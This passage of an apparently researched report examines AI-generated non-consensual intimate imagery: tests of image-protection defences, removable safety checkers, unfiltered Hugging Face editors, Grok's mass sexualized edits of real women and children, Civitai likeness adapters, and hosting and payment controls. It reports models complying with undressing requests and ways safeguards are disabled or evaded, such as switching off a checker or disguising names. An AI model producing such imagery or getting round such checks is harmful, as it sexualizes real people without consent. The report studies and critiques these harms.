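where N is 1 if a detector finds an exposed body part and 0 if it does not, and E measures the proportion of exposed skin. A score of 1 means that the defence prevented nudity completely. The table shows the average scores when the defender had protected the picture against an edit of the body.

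| Defence | Edit of exactly that region | Region enlarged by 7 pixels | Body and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.194 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.257 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.385 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.278 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and it depended on the defender correctly predicting which region would be edited. Its score fell to 0.457 when the region grew by 15 pixels and to 0.283 at 31 pixels. Editing software often enlarges and softens the region by default to hide the seam, so the protection can weaken even when nobody is trying to defeat it. DiffVax also left visible noise on the photographs, which few people would accept.

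Qiwei and colleagues conclude that realistic changes to the region break every method. That slightly overstates AdvPaint's failure, since it still scored 0.739 after the 7-pixel enlargement, against 0.146 for unprotected pictures. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than the conclusion suggests, because even when the region matched exactly, pictures with either defence scored lower than pictures with none.

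The score measures nudity but not whether the person is recognizable, which also matters for NCII. With the exact region, a face-recognition network's similarity score fell from 0.602 for unprotected pictures to about 0.1 with PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard or AdvPaint. This drop could be a benefit if the edit had distorted the face, but a perturbation can also lower a recognition network's score without changing what people see. The researchers also consider a defence insufficient if it leaves the body sexualized.

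Earlier evaluations relied on measures that compare pictures pixel by pixel. In *BODYBENCH*, two common ones had almost no correlation with DefenseScore (−0.16 and −0.18). A defence can greatly change the colours and background while the picture still shows a nude body, so good results on those measures were not evidence of protection.

The benchmark used only one attacking model, the one the defences had been built for. Newer models might be harder to disrupt. The attacks also did not remove the perturbation first, a step that other research has found to weaken such defences substantially. Both choices favour the defences, so the scores may overstate how well they would work in practice. Qiwei and colleagues do not rule out a better method, and they published the dataset so others can test defences against more realistic edits.

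Even with a better method, the owner would have to choose the perturbation before posting the photograph, while the attacker can choose the model and the region to edit years later. The owner also cannot protect copies that are already online or pictures that friends and schools post, and an attacker may need only one of them.

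## Pipelines and who decides which parts run

Whoever runs the pipeline chooses its models and decides whether a filter runs, so two people can download identical files and end up with very different protection. Someone who protects a photograph before posting it cannot choose which models other people will run on it.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the system came with a safety checker that looked for sexual content. An image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector, e, and the checker compares e with stored vectors for unwanted concepts, k₁ to kₘ. It flags the picture if

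cos(e, kᵢ) > τᵢ for any i

where τᵢ is the threshold for concept i. The program then withholds the picture.

The denoising network does not use the checker's output, so it produces the same image whether or not a checker runs afterward. Kamachee and colleagues note that people who downloaded the system could trivially disable the checker.

The position of a checker in the pipeline also matters. If the checker runs before an inpainting module edits a picture, it does not examine the edited version. A pipeline can therefore include a working checker and still return pictures that the checker would have blocked.

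### Why approving the parts does not approve the whole

Suppose one adapter draws a particular mayor and another imitates the grainy look of police camera footage. A reviewer who tests each alone might find only campaign posters and film scenes, but someone who combines them can fabricate evidence of a crime. In general, if r(S) is the rate of harmful pictures from a set of parts S, then r({a}) = 0 and r({b}) = 0 do not imply r({a, b}) = 0.

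Testing every set soon becomes impossible as the number of optional parts grows. Each part is either in or out, so n parts give 2ⁿ possible sets, or 1,048,576 for 20 parts. If the parts are adapters that can each be off or run at one of five strengths, 20 of them give 6²⁰ settings, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Order adds more possibilities when the parts edit a picture in turn, but not when the program simply adds adapters to the same weights.

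Testing even every pair of adapters would be impractical for a large hosting site. The 446,000 adapters that people trained on Civitai in 2024 form about 99 billion pairs. At one test a second, checking each pair once would take more than 3,000 years.

There are too many combinations to test them all, but testing some can still be useful. Many adapters fit only one family of base models, most combinations are harmless or useless, and a site could start with the ones people actually share. Checking the finished picture avoids the problem, because one check is enough however many parts produced the picture, but someone has to run it.

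Responsibility for a pipeline can be spread out, just as its parts are. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) warns businesses that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties. A business that approves a familiar platform has not reviewed the particular model and app it plans to use, or their safeguards.

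### Ready-made workflows

Stable Diffusion 1.x was not especially easy to use by itself. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the people who misused it for NCII mostly depicted celebrities at first. Personalization and inpainting then made it possible to depict almost anyone. Volunteers also built friendlier interfaces and shared ready-made workflows that people without technical skills could use.

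A workflow is a saved file that records which parts to load, how to connect them and which settings to use. One person works out a combination, and others can open the file and supply their own picture or prompt. That person also decides whether the workflow includes a safety checker, and later users may never notice if one is missing.

As with shared adapters, this means that extra work deters casual users less. But a public workflow also lists its parts, so a hosting site can test that exact combination instead of guessing which of the million possible combinations people will use.

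### What a hosted service can check

A hosted service spares the user the remaining work and the need for a suitable graphics card. It also puts someone else in charge of the pipeline.

| Where the pipeline runs | Who chooses the parts | Who can block a picture |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer | The user | Only the user |
| A demonstration page on a hosting site | The page's author | The author, and perhaps the site |
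| A company's app or chatbot | The company | The company |

When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change, the operator can check the photograph, the request and the result, and compare them. A checker that examines only the result cannot tell whether a nude picture shows a real person or an invented one. If the operator still has the upload, it can see that the same person was clothed in the original. The comparison does not show whether that person consented, but the operator can refuse all such edits.

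The operator must want to do this. A service that sells nudified images has no reason to block them, and some services hide what they sell. Priyadarshini (2026), in *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking*, describes hundreds of such apps that posed as things like pet-photo editors.

An operator that is reluctant to filter may still depend on another company for computing, and that company can impose a filter until the operator moves elsewhere. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse* describes an early case. After 404 Media investigated what people were making with Civitai's image generator, Civitai's cloud provider, OctoML, introduced a filter that stopped users from generating sexually explicit images. OctoML then ended the relationship. Civitai began looking for another provider and told its users to complain to OctoML.

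### Image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face distributes models for download and also hosts Spaces, web pages where people can run a model without installing anything. A Space's author writes the program that connects the user to the model. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the filters, models and user requests on these pages in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a study for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

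To study the filters, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, on 25 June. They then had a language model read the code of each Space that produced images or video. Only 3 percent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Senator Margaret Hassan's letter to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) puts the sample at nearly 500 Spaces, so 3 percent is about 15. Most of these used Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, which an ordinary visitor to a Space cannot switch off.

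Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misread some of the code. The review could also miss a filter on another company's server if a Space sends its requests there. The sample covered many kinds of image and video tools, not only those that edit photographs of people. These limitations are unlikely to turn 3 percent into a large share.

For the test of the models, Bouchaud and Semenzin used a much smaller sample, the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed as most relevant. That ranking does not measure use, although some news reports called them the most used or most popular tools. The researchers gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to show her topless, with no attempt to evade safeguards. Seven of the nine complied. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for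 the whole site, but whatever training-time safeguards the seven had did not stop a direct request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise these Spaces for sexual use. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

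Sexual requests made up 73 percent of these submissions. Of those, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, or about 61 percent of all submissions. Women made up 95 percent of the people targeted. About 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 50, targeted a minor. Recognizable public figures appeared in 3.6 percent of requests, though the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real.

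Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more such requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces, but 73 percent is not necessarily a lower bound for ordinary image editors. People whom Gemini or ChatGPT has refused may look for a less restrictive tool, while people who want to remove a background can use any editor. The constant errors could also have distorted the count, because the researchers deliberately logged no accounts or addresses, so one person who reworded a failed request ten times would count ten times. The experiment is good evidence that people seek out these tools for abuse, but weaker evidence of how many do.

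Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. According to Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs. Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacles and to say which safeguards it was responsible for and which were the responsibility of a Space's author, the model's developer or any other provider.

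Hugging Face may be right about live filtering. Authors write their own programs, and a universal filter would presumably have to recognize prompts and pictures in whatever form each program handles them. But the company could also test the Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that in August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and ran it on the site. The prototype makes it hard to argue that Hugging Face cannot find such Spaces, though it does not show whether the company could filter every request. An author could also replace a Space's model after it passed the test, so the site would have to repeat the test whenever the program changed.

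### Grok and the operator that could have refused

Responsibility for Grok's image editor was not divided this way. xAI made the model, kept its weights private and owned X, the social network where the results appeared. From late December 2025, users asked Grok's public account to alter photographs of women and children that people had posted on X, and the account published the altered pictures. xAI could have checked every photograph, request and result.

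Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand.

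The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, made a separate estimate from a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's counts. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provides a third analysis.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
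|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65% |

The definitions explain much of the difference. In the AI Forensics analysis, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire presented as women. Those women account for about 43 percent of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41 percent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included people in underwear or swimwear, so its total of about three million covers more than nudes. It found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, not counting errors in classification.

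Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that researcher Genevieve Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day in early January. That early count now looks low, since the newspaper's 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days average more than 8,300 an hour.

Grok typically refused to produce nudes but would show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A checker that looks only for nudity would probably have passed many of these pictures. The problem was much clearer from the request and the original photograph, since users were openly asking for a real person to be undressed.

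X restricted the feature in stages. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. In mid-January X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

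The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Some people may have moved there, and what they generated would not have appeared in counts of public posts. xAI operated all of these services but at first applied the new rules only on X, so what users could generate depended on which service's pipeline handled the request.

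Because xAI had kept the weights private, it could impose new rules within days, and it could have imposed them before the first request. Enforcement was still incomplete months after the company's pledge, when journalists found sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The pictures disappeared shortly after the journalists asked about them.

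## What people build and download on model-sharing sites

A hosting site learns much less about what people generate with its models than a company like xAI does by running its own, because the site's users download the models and run them at home. But the files are public, along with their names, tags and download counts, so researchers can count the kinds of models people build and share.

### Adapters of real people

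Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRA adapters. The tag covered more than film stars and musicians. Over a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

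The researchers then hand-labelled a second sample of 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, the first family of models from Black Forest Labs. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,081 were meant to depict real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women.

| Base model | Hugging Face: models of real people | Civitai: models of real people |
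|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the increase to Flux's better pictures and the ease of training adapters for it. They also report that 44.3 percent of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai that December were of real people. That figure may be somewhat high, because the labelled sample left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads. A December upload had to reach that number quickly to be included, and adapters of famous people may gain downloads faster than others.

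The figures of 20 pictures and 15 minutes for making such an adapter are at the low end of the range. Some uploaders said they used only 20 pictures, but some of the most popular models took around 200. The 15-minute figure comes from a video tutorial that required 24 GB of graphics memory, and the researchers did not time the process.

2,804 people had uploaded celebrity models. The most active uploaded 975, less than 3 percent of the total, and almost half uploaded only one. Few of them probably did it for the money, at least on Civitai, where tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

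The 14.9 million downloads do not measure how much abuse occurred, because one person may download an adapter and never use it, while another makes thousands of images with it. The site also cannot tell what the images show. Uploaders tagged only 77 of the celebrity models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work), but tagged 4,998 "sexy". They had good reason to avoid the explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Users can also combine an adapter trained on ordinary portraits with one that adds nudity. The scarcity of explicit tags is therefore weak evidence that people used the models innocently.

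A file's tags can also be inaccurate. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) reports that hosting sites still rely heavily on uploaders' own tags, descriptions and sample pictures for moderation, even though uploaders may not disclose that an adapter can reproduce a real person or sexual content.

### How much of Civitai is sexual

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026), Wagner and Cetinic examined about 40.6 million pictures and 231,000 models from Civitai's first two years. About 94 percent of the models were adapters or similar add-ons that need a base model to work. Civitai had flagged 33,804 of the adapters, or 15 percent, as depicting real people, which is close to the number that Hawkins and colleagues found through the "Celebrity" tag. Wagner and Cetinic identified 16,078 different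 individuals from the names, so many people had more than one adapter depicting them. Some uploaders had replaced letters in the names with similar-looking numbers or symbols to avoid detection.

The share of pictures on Civitai rated NSFW rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This measure is very broad because Wagner and Cetinic counted every picture above the site's mildest rating, and the next rating up includes revealing clothing and some violence. They also caution that automatic classifiers are more likely to mislabel pictures of women as explicit.

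Explicit pictures of invented adults or cartoon characters are not NCII. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so if it enforced the rule at all well, NCII would be a small part of the 80 percent. The figure is good evidence that people use these tools for sexual content in general, but little evidence of how often they make such content of someone who has not consented.

Adapter files sometimes preserve the captions from their training pictures, which can reveal more than the uploader's description does. Wagner and Cetinic looked for captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning software for about 11,000. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual term, and 5.6 percent had terms for sexualized depictions of children. Most of the captions came from software trained on an anime website that uses many sexual terms.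 People also use this software on photographs, so some of the terms may be mistakes. The captions are still useful evidence because the training program writes them into the file regardless of how the uploader advertises the model.

Counts from other hosting sites depend heavily on how researchers search. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that uploaders openly advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947. Of these, 22,806 were LoRA adapters, and about three-quarters offered sexual content. The researchers counted each version of a model and each copy on another site separately. They also included many models whose only violation was reproducing copyrighted characters.

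Only 935 of these models were labelled as depicting real people, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The later study used keywords drawn from the sites' rules, which would miss an adapter listed only under an actor's name. It also ran until May 2026, a year after Civitai banned models of real people. Neither figure is an estimate of how many such models exist.

### What people pay others to make

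Users who cannot make an adapter can pay someone else to make one. Civitai lets them post "bounties", requests with a reward that other users compete to win. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62 percent asked for a LoRA adapter and 30 percent for pictures, so most requesters wanted a tool they could reuse. Requesters awarded the reward in 84 percent of cases. The reward averaged $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the rest, not counting any payments arranged privately.

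NSFW requests made up 48 percent of all requests, and more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter definition than Wagner and Cetinic, counting a request as NSFW if at least one example picture reached the level of partial nudity, adult themes or graphic violence. When they used OpenAI's moderation tool instead, it flagged 31 percent of the requests that had pictures. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it rose steadily under Civitai's own ratings.

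The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were NSFW. The NSFW count may be too low, because the AI model they used to identify real people would not process very explicit pictures. For requests that Civitai's ratings marked as NSFW, they gave the model only the title and description, so it could have missed a person who appeared only in an example picture.

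The other 299 requests are hard to interpret. Someone who pays for an ordinary likeness of an actor may want a harmless portrait or plan to combine the likeness with a sexual adapter at home. Ghosh and colleagues say their data cover what people requested, but not why they requested it or what they did with the results.

Consent is just as hard to judge from a public request. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman pictured was his wife. Nobody could check these claims, and the people depicted had no way to confirm that they had agreed.

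Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people's likenesses, limiting the likenesses to work-safe pictures and non-commercial use. The notice was missing from 14 percent of the ordinary requests for real people and 42 percent of the NSFW ones. It mattered most on the NSFW requests, though only ten of them lacked it.

### Which video generators people use for sexual content

Much of the newer sexual material is video. To find out which open video generators people use to make it, Kamachee and colleagues chose ten popular families of models and searched for their names in three places. They counted posts on six Reddit forums, three for general AI art and three for NSFW content. They also counted specialized models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, and finally videos on Civitai. For each family they calculated

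ratio = (share of NSFW search results) / (share of other search results)

Each entry in the table gives a family's share of ordinary results, then its share of NSFW results, with the ratio in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the family's share of NSFW results is larger than its share of ordinary results.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
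| Wan 2.x | 16% → 40% (2.54) | 41% → 62% (1.50) | 91% → 94% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% → 46% (1.90) | 9% → 8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% → 6% (0.70) | 24% → 16% (0.67) | 3% → 5% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 11% → 0.5% (0.04) | 3% → 6% (2.33) | 6% → 1% (0.17) |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four families disproportionately for NSFW content. The evidence is fairly good for Alibaba's Wan, which has a ratio above 1 in every column. The other three each exceed 1 in only one column, and LTX-Video's ratios range from 0.04 to 2.33. The remaining six families had ratios below 1 wherever there were data. Some of those ratios may be too low, because "cosmos" and "mochi" are also ordinary words, so searching a general art forum for them could turn up pictures of space or rice cakes.

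Wan accounted for 94 percent of the NSFW videos on Civitai and 91 percent of the ordinary ones, so its share of NSFW videos is roughly what one would expect from its popularity.

A low ratio does not mean a model is safe, either. Kamachee and colleagues got a ratio of 0.58 when they ran the Reddit search for Grok's video generator in November 2025, a few weeks before the surge of sexualized pictures from Grok's image editor.

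### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues also looked for safeguards in the technical reports and licences of the same ten families, and wrote to the developers. Only CogVideoX's developers replied.

| Model family | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | Licence prohibits NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
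| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | One item |
| LTX-Video | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| CogVideoX | Yes, by email, without details | Yes, by email, without details | No mention |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | No mention | Two items |
| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
| Cosmos | No mention | Yes, including CSAM | One sentence |
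| Mochi 1 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers reported using refusal tuning, concept erasure or a staged release, or testing a model under fine-tuning. The developers may have done more than they published, as the email about CogVideoX shows, and the researchers read only English-language reports.

Alibaba reported that it scored all of Wan's training data for NSFW content and filtered out what was inappropriate, yet Wan became the most prominent open model for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filter was not a strong safeguard. They may be right, but Alibaba did not say how strict the filter was or how much it removed. Users have also made large numbers of adapters that specialize video models in sexual content. A search result for "Wan" could refer to the base model or to one of these adapters, so the counts don't show whether the filter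 was weak or users later undid a good one. Testing the unmodified model would help determine which happened.

Across the ten families, reported safeguards do not predict use. Mochi 1's developer reported none, and the model's ratio was 0.05 on both available measures. Stable Video Diffusion had a ratio of nearly 2 on Reddit, although its licence prohibits NCII in two sections. With so few models, differences in quality and popularity could easily hide any effect of the safeguards. The comparison of Stable Diffusion's filtered and unfiltered generations is more informative because those models at least came from one developer.

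All these video figures concern NSFW content in general. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for NSFW content is also popular for NCII, because searching for NCII directly would raise legal and ethical problems. As a partial check, Cui and colleagues ran a detector on 8,203 videos from the anonymous forum where people request and post sexual images of real people. The detector attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 percent to HunyuanVideo. This supports the assumption for Wan but contradicts the idea that Stable Video Diffusion is a leading tool for NCII.

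### From celebrities to private people

Hosting sites mostly hold adapters of famous people, but private people were the subject of more than half of the sexual material that Cui and colleagues collected from the forum, and of 60.3 percent of the videos. Users posted 16,876 requests, three-quarters of them for people who were not celebrities. Matches between faces in the requests and in later posts suggest that about 23 percent of all requests were fulfilled.

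The researchers used an AI system to tell celebrities from private people, and it classified 88 of 100 test pictures correctly. It might misclassify a minor public figure as a private person, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a three-to-one difference.

Users of the forum also shared links to 4,216 models. Uploaders had described 1,451 of these as NSFW, and 864 of those were LoRA adapters, each made to depict a particular person. Of these adapters, 98.6 percent depicted female celebrities. An adapter of a famous actor can attract thousands of downloads, but hardly anyone outside a classmate's own circle would want one of that classmate. People also don't need an adapter to target a classmate, because newer tools can work from a single photograph. Counting adapters on hosting sites therefore greatly understates the abuse of private people.

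People on the forum seem to prefer tools they can run themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that 75 percent of resource requests there were for tools for independent generation. Nearly 90 percent of reactions to a shared LoRA adapter were positive, while 30 percent of reactions to links for commercial undressing services were negative.

Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five sexual images or videos. Together these accounts posted about a fifth of the total, and one of them posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others practical advice on making such material. More than 90 percent of posts on the forum are anonymous, so there could be equally prolific makers who can't be identified or counted.

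Much of the exchange takes place out of public view. Some makers advertised paid commissions through private messages, and users posted invitations to closed chat groups. The most serious material may be the hardest to find. Hawkins and colleagues found no models built to produce photorealistic depictions of children on the public sites, but they note that people usually share such material in more restricted places.

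### Whether the adapters made the difference

People clearly download adapters in large numbers and recommend them to others who want to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Showing that adapters caused this abuse would require knowing how much of it people would have committed without them.

Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which base model had produced each fully synthetic image from the forum. It attributed 36.4 percent of the celebrity images to SDXL but only 18.2 percent of the images of private people. The researchers think this is because so many SDXL adapters depict celebrities. If so, adapters affect how people make images of celebrities, and perhaps how many they make. But the detector identifies only the base model, so it cannot confirm that anyone used an adapter for a given image. The large number of private victims also shows that the lack of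 an adapter is not much of an obstacle to a user who has a photograph.

Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models advertised for prohibited or restricted uses, most of them probably adapters, and 18 of the base models behind them. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the resulting pictures from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The specialized models averaged 3.12 on the full set of prompts, 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, and 3.49 when the prompt included the special words their developers recommended. So the specialized models produced more harmful pictures, mainly on prompts that matched their purpose, but the base models could already produce fairly harmful ones.

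This test misses what may be the most damaging thing an adapter can do. If a base model can already draw a nude picture of an invented woman, and an adapter changes only her face to a real person's, the judge might give both pictures the same score, though only the second could be NCII.

Some people who could not download an adapter would also have found another way, such as a face-swap app, an image editor or a hosted undressing service. Others might have given up. None of these studies followed individual users, so they don't show how many would have done each.

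Civitai would be the best place to trace the effect of particular adapters, because the records that Wagner and Cetinic collected there show which models and adapters were used to make individual pictures. But Civitai does not allow sexual pictures of real people, so people who make NCII have to post it elsewhere, usually without any record of the adapters they used.

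## Controls at hosting sites and payment companies

A hosting site receives a finished adapter before strangers can download it. At that point the site has the file, the uploader's account, the declared base model, the description and the sample pictures. It can refuse the file, hide it from search, delete it or close the account, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### What a site can check

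A site could have people review every file before listing it. In 2024, Civitai's users trained about 1,200 adapters a day on the site. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 13 eight-hour shifts a day. Adapters trained elsewhere would add to the load, but volume alone does not rule out human review.

It is hard to decide what a reviewer should look for, because uploaders write the descriptions and choose the sample pictures, and can make both look innocent. The declared base model is easier to check, because an adapter's matrices must match the shapes of the layers they change. The site can also load the adapter and generate its own test pictures.

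A test that looks only for nudity would flag lawful adult content too. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, argue that a test for NCII must also check whether the result preserves the identity of the person in the original photograph. For an image editor that turns photograph x into picture y, the site could flag the editor if

y shows nudity and cos(v(x), v(y)) > τ

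where v is again the identity vector and τ is a threshold. This does not carry over neatly to an adapter of a real person, because the likeness is in the weights and there is no x to compare. The site can compare test pictures with photographs of celebrities, but recognizing private people would require a database of everybody's faces. Many likeness adapters would also produce nothing but ordinary portraits in a test, since users add the nudity later with another adapter.

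A site could instead require uploaders to prove that the person an adapter depicts has agreed to it. The site would have to verify that person's identity, confirm that the adapter depicts them, and let them withdraw consent. Even then, someone who agrees to an adapter for portraits has not agreed to sexual pictures, and the site cannot see which a user makes on their own computer. An uploader can also avoid the check by presenting a private person as an invented character.

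After a removal, the site can keep the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and block any upload with the same hash. This takes little computation and produces almost no false alarms, but it misses altered files because their hashes differ. A method more tolerant of alterations would compare the weight changes themselves, using the product BA rather than the stored matrices, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. Neither method would recognize a new adapter trained on other photographs of the same person.

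Banning accounts works best when a few people upload most of the material. On Civitai, almost half of the users who uploaded celebrity models uploaded only one, so a ban after the first offence would often have prevented no further uploads. A banned user can also open another account, unless the site verifies identities.

Removing a file from search hides it from people who browse, but anyone with a direct link can still download it. It also doesn't affect indexes on other websites, which mattered a great deal after Civitai changed its rules.

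### How Civitai came to ban real people

Civitai's earlier ban on sexual pictures of real people did not cover adapters that depicted them, so users could still download those adapters and make such pictures at home. The site joined a set of child-safety commitments in April 2024 and sent its first progress report that July, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design three month progress report*. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes a text filter that covered 18,000 concepts and their permutations at the start of 2025. Civitai had also built adapters that prevented certain kinds of content from appearing together, an unusual use of add-ons as safeguards. In March 2025 it began scanning generated images with a model that processes both pictures and text. These measures could limit what people generated on Civitai's servers, but not what they did with downloaded files.

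Payment companies then pushed Civitai further than it had gone by itself, making it prohibit several more categories of content in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the new rules also covered self-harm, hypnosis and firearms pointed at people. Civitai kept the models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them. The loss of income can't have mattered much to most makers, who had earned little from tips.

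These concessions did not satisfy the card processor. In May, Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from the 23rd, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* describes. After that day, users could no longer start new memberships or buy the site's currency, which they spend on generating images.

The day before the cut-off, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) extends the ban to private individuals and to fan art of a film character that shows the actor's face. Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before removing them.

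Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but it called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to finish it that week. The American law it cited, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove intimate images that people report, not adapters that draw ordinary portraits. The payment companies therefore seem to have been the immediate cause, although the laws may have influenced them.

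Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under its ban, according to research by Wagner and Cetinic cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That figure is plausible, since Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 by the end of 2024 and uploads were rising fast. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily".

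### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai users had begun organizing an archive earlier in May, when the payment trouble became public, and the grace period gave them more time. They gathered in a chat group with hundreds of members, downloaded models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some used software that copied files in batches. By July 2025, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face.

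The copies had generic names, so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. The archivists built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name, old Civitai link or hash and get sample pictures and links to the copies. 404 Media found the 5,000 by checking that website against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and their hashes.

So Hugging Face could probably also have found many of the copies. If the archivists had left the files unchanged, comparing hashes would have identified every exact copy, even if it had been renamed. The obstacle was partly policy. Hugging Face's rule against non-consensual sexual content did not explicitly cover models of real people, and a likeness adapter is not itself sexual content, though someone can use it to make some.

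By the two minimum counts, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. Many of the rest survived elsewhere, since people had already downloaded many of them and others moved to different sites. The archivists may also have started with the models people wanted most, in which case a tenth of the files could account for much more than a tenth of the use. But a casual user who had found an actor's adapter with an ordinary search now had to know about a second website.

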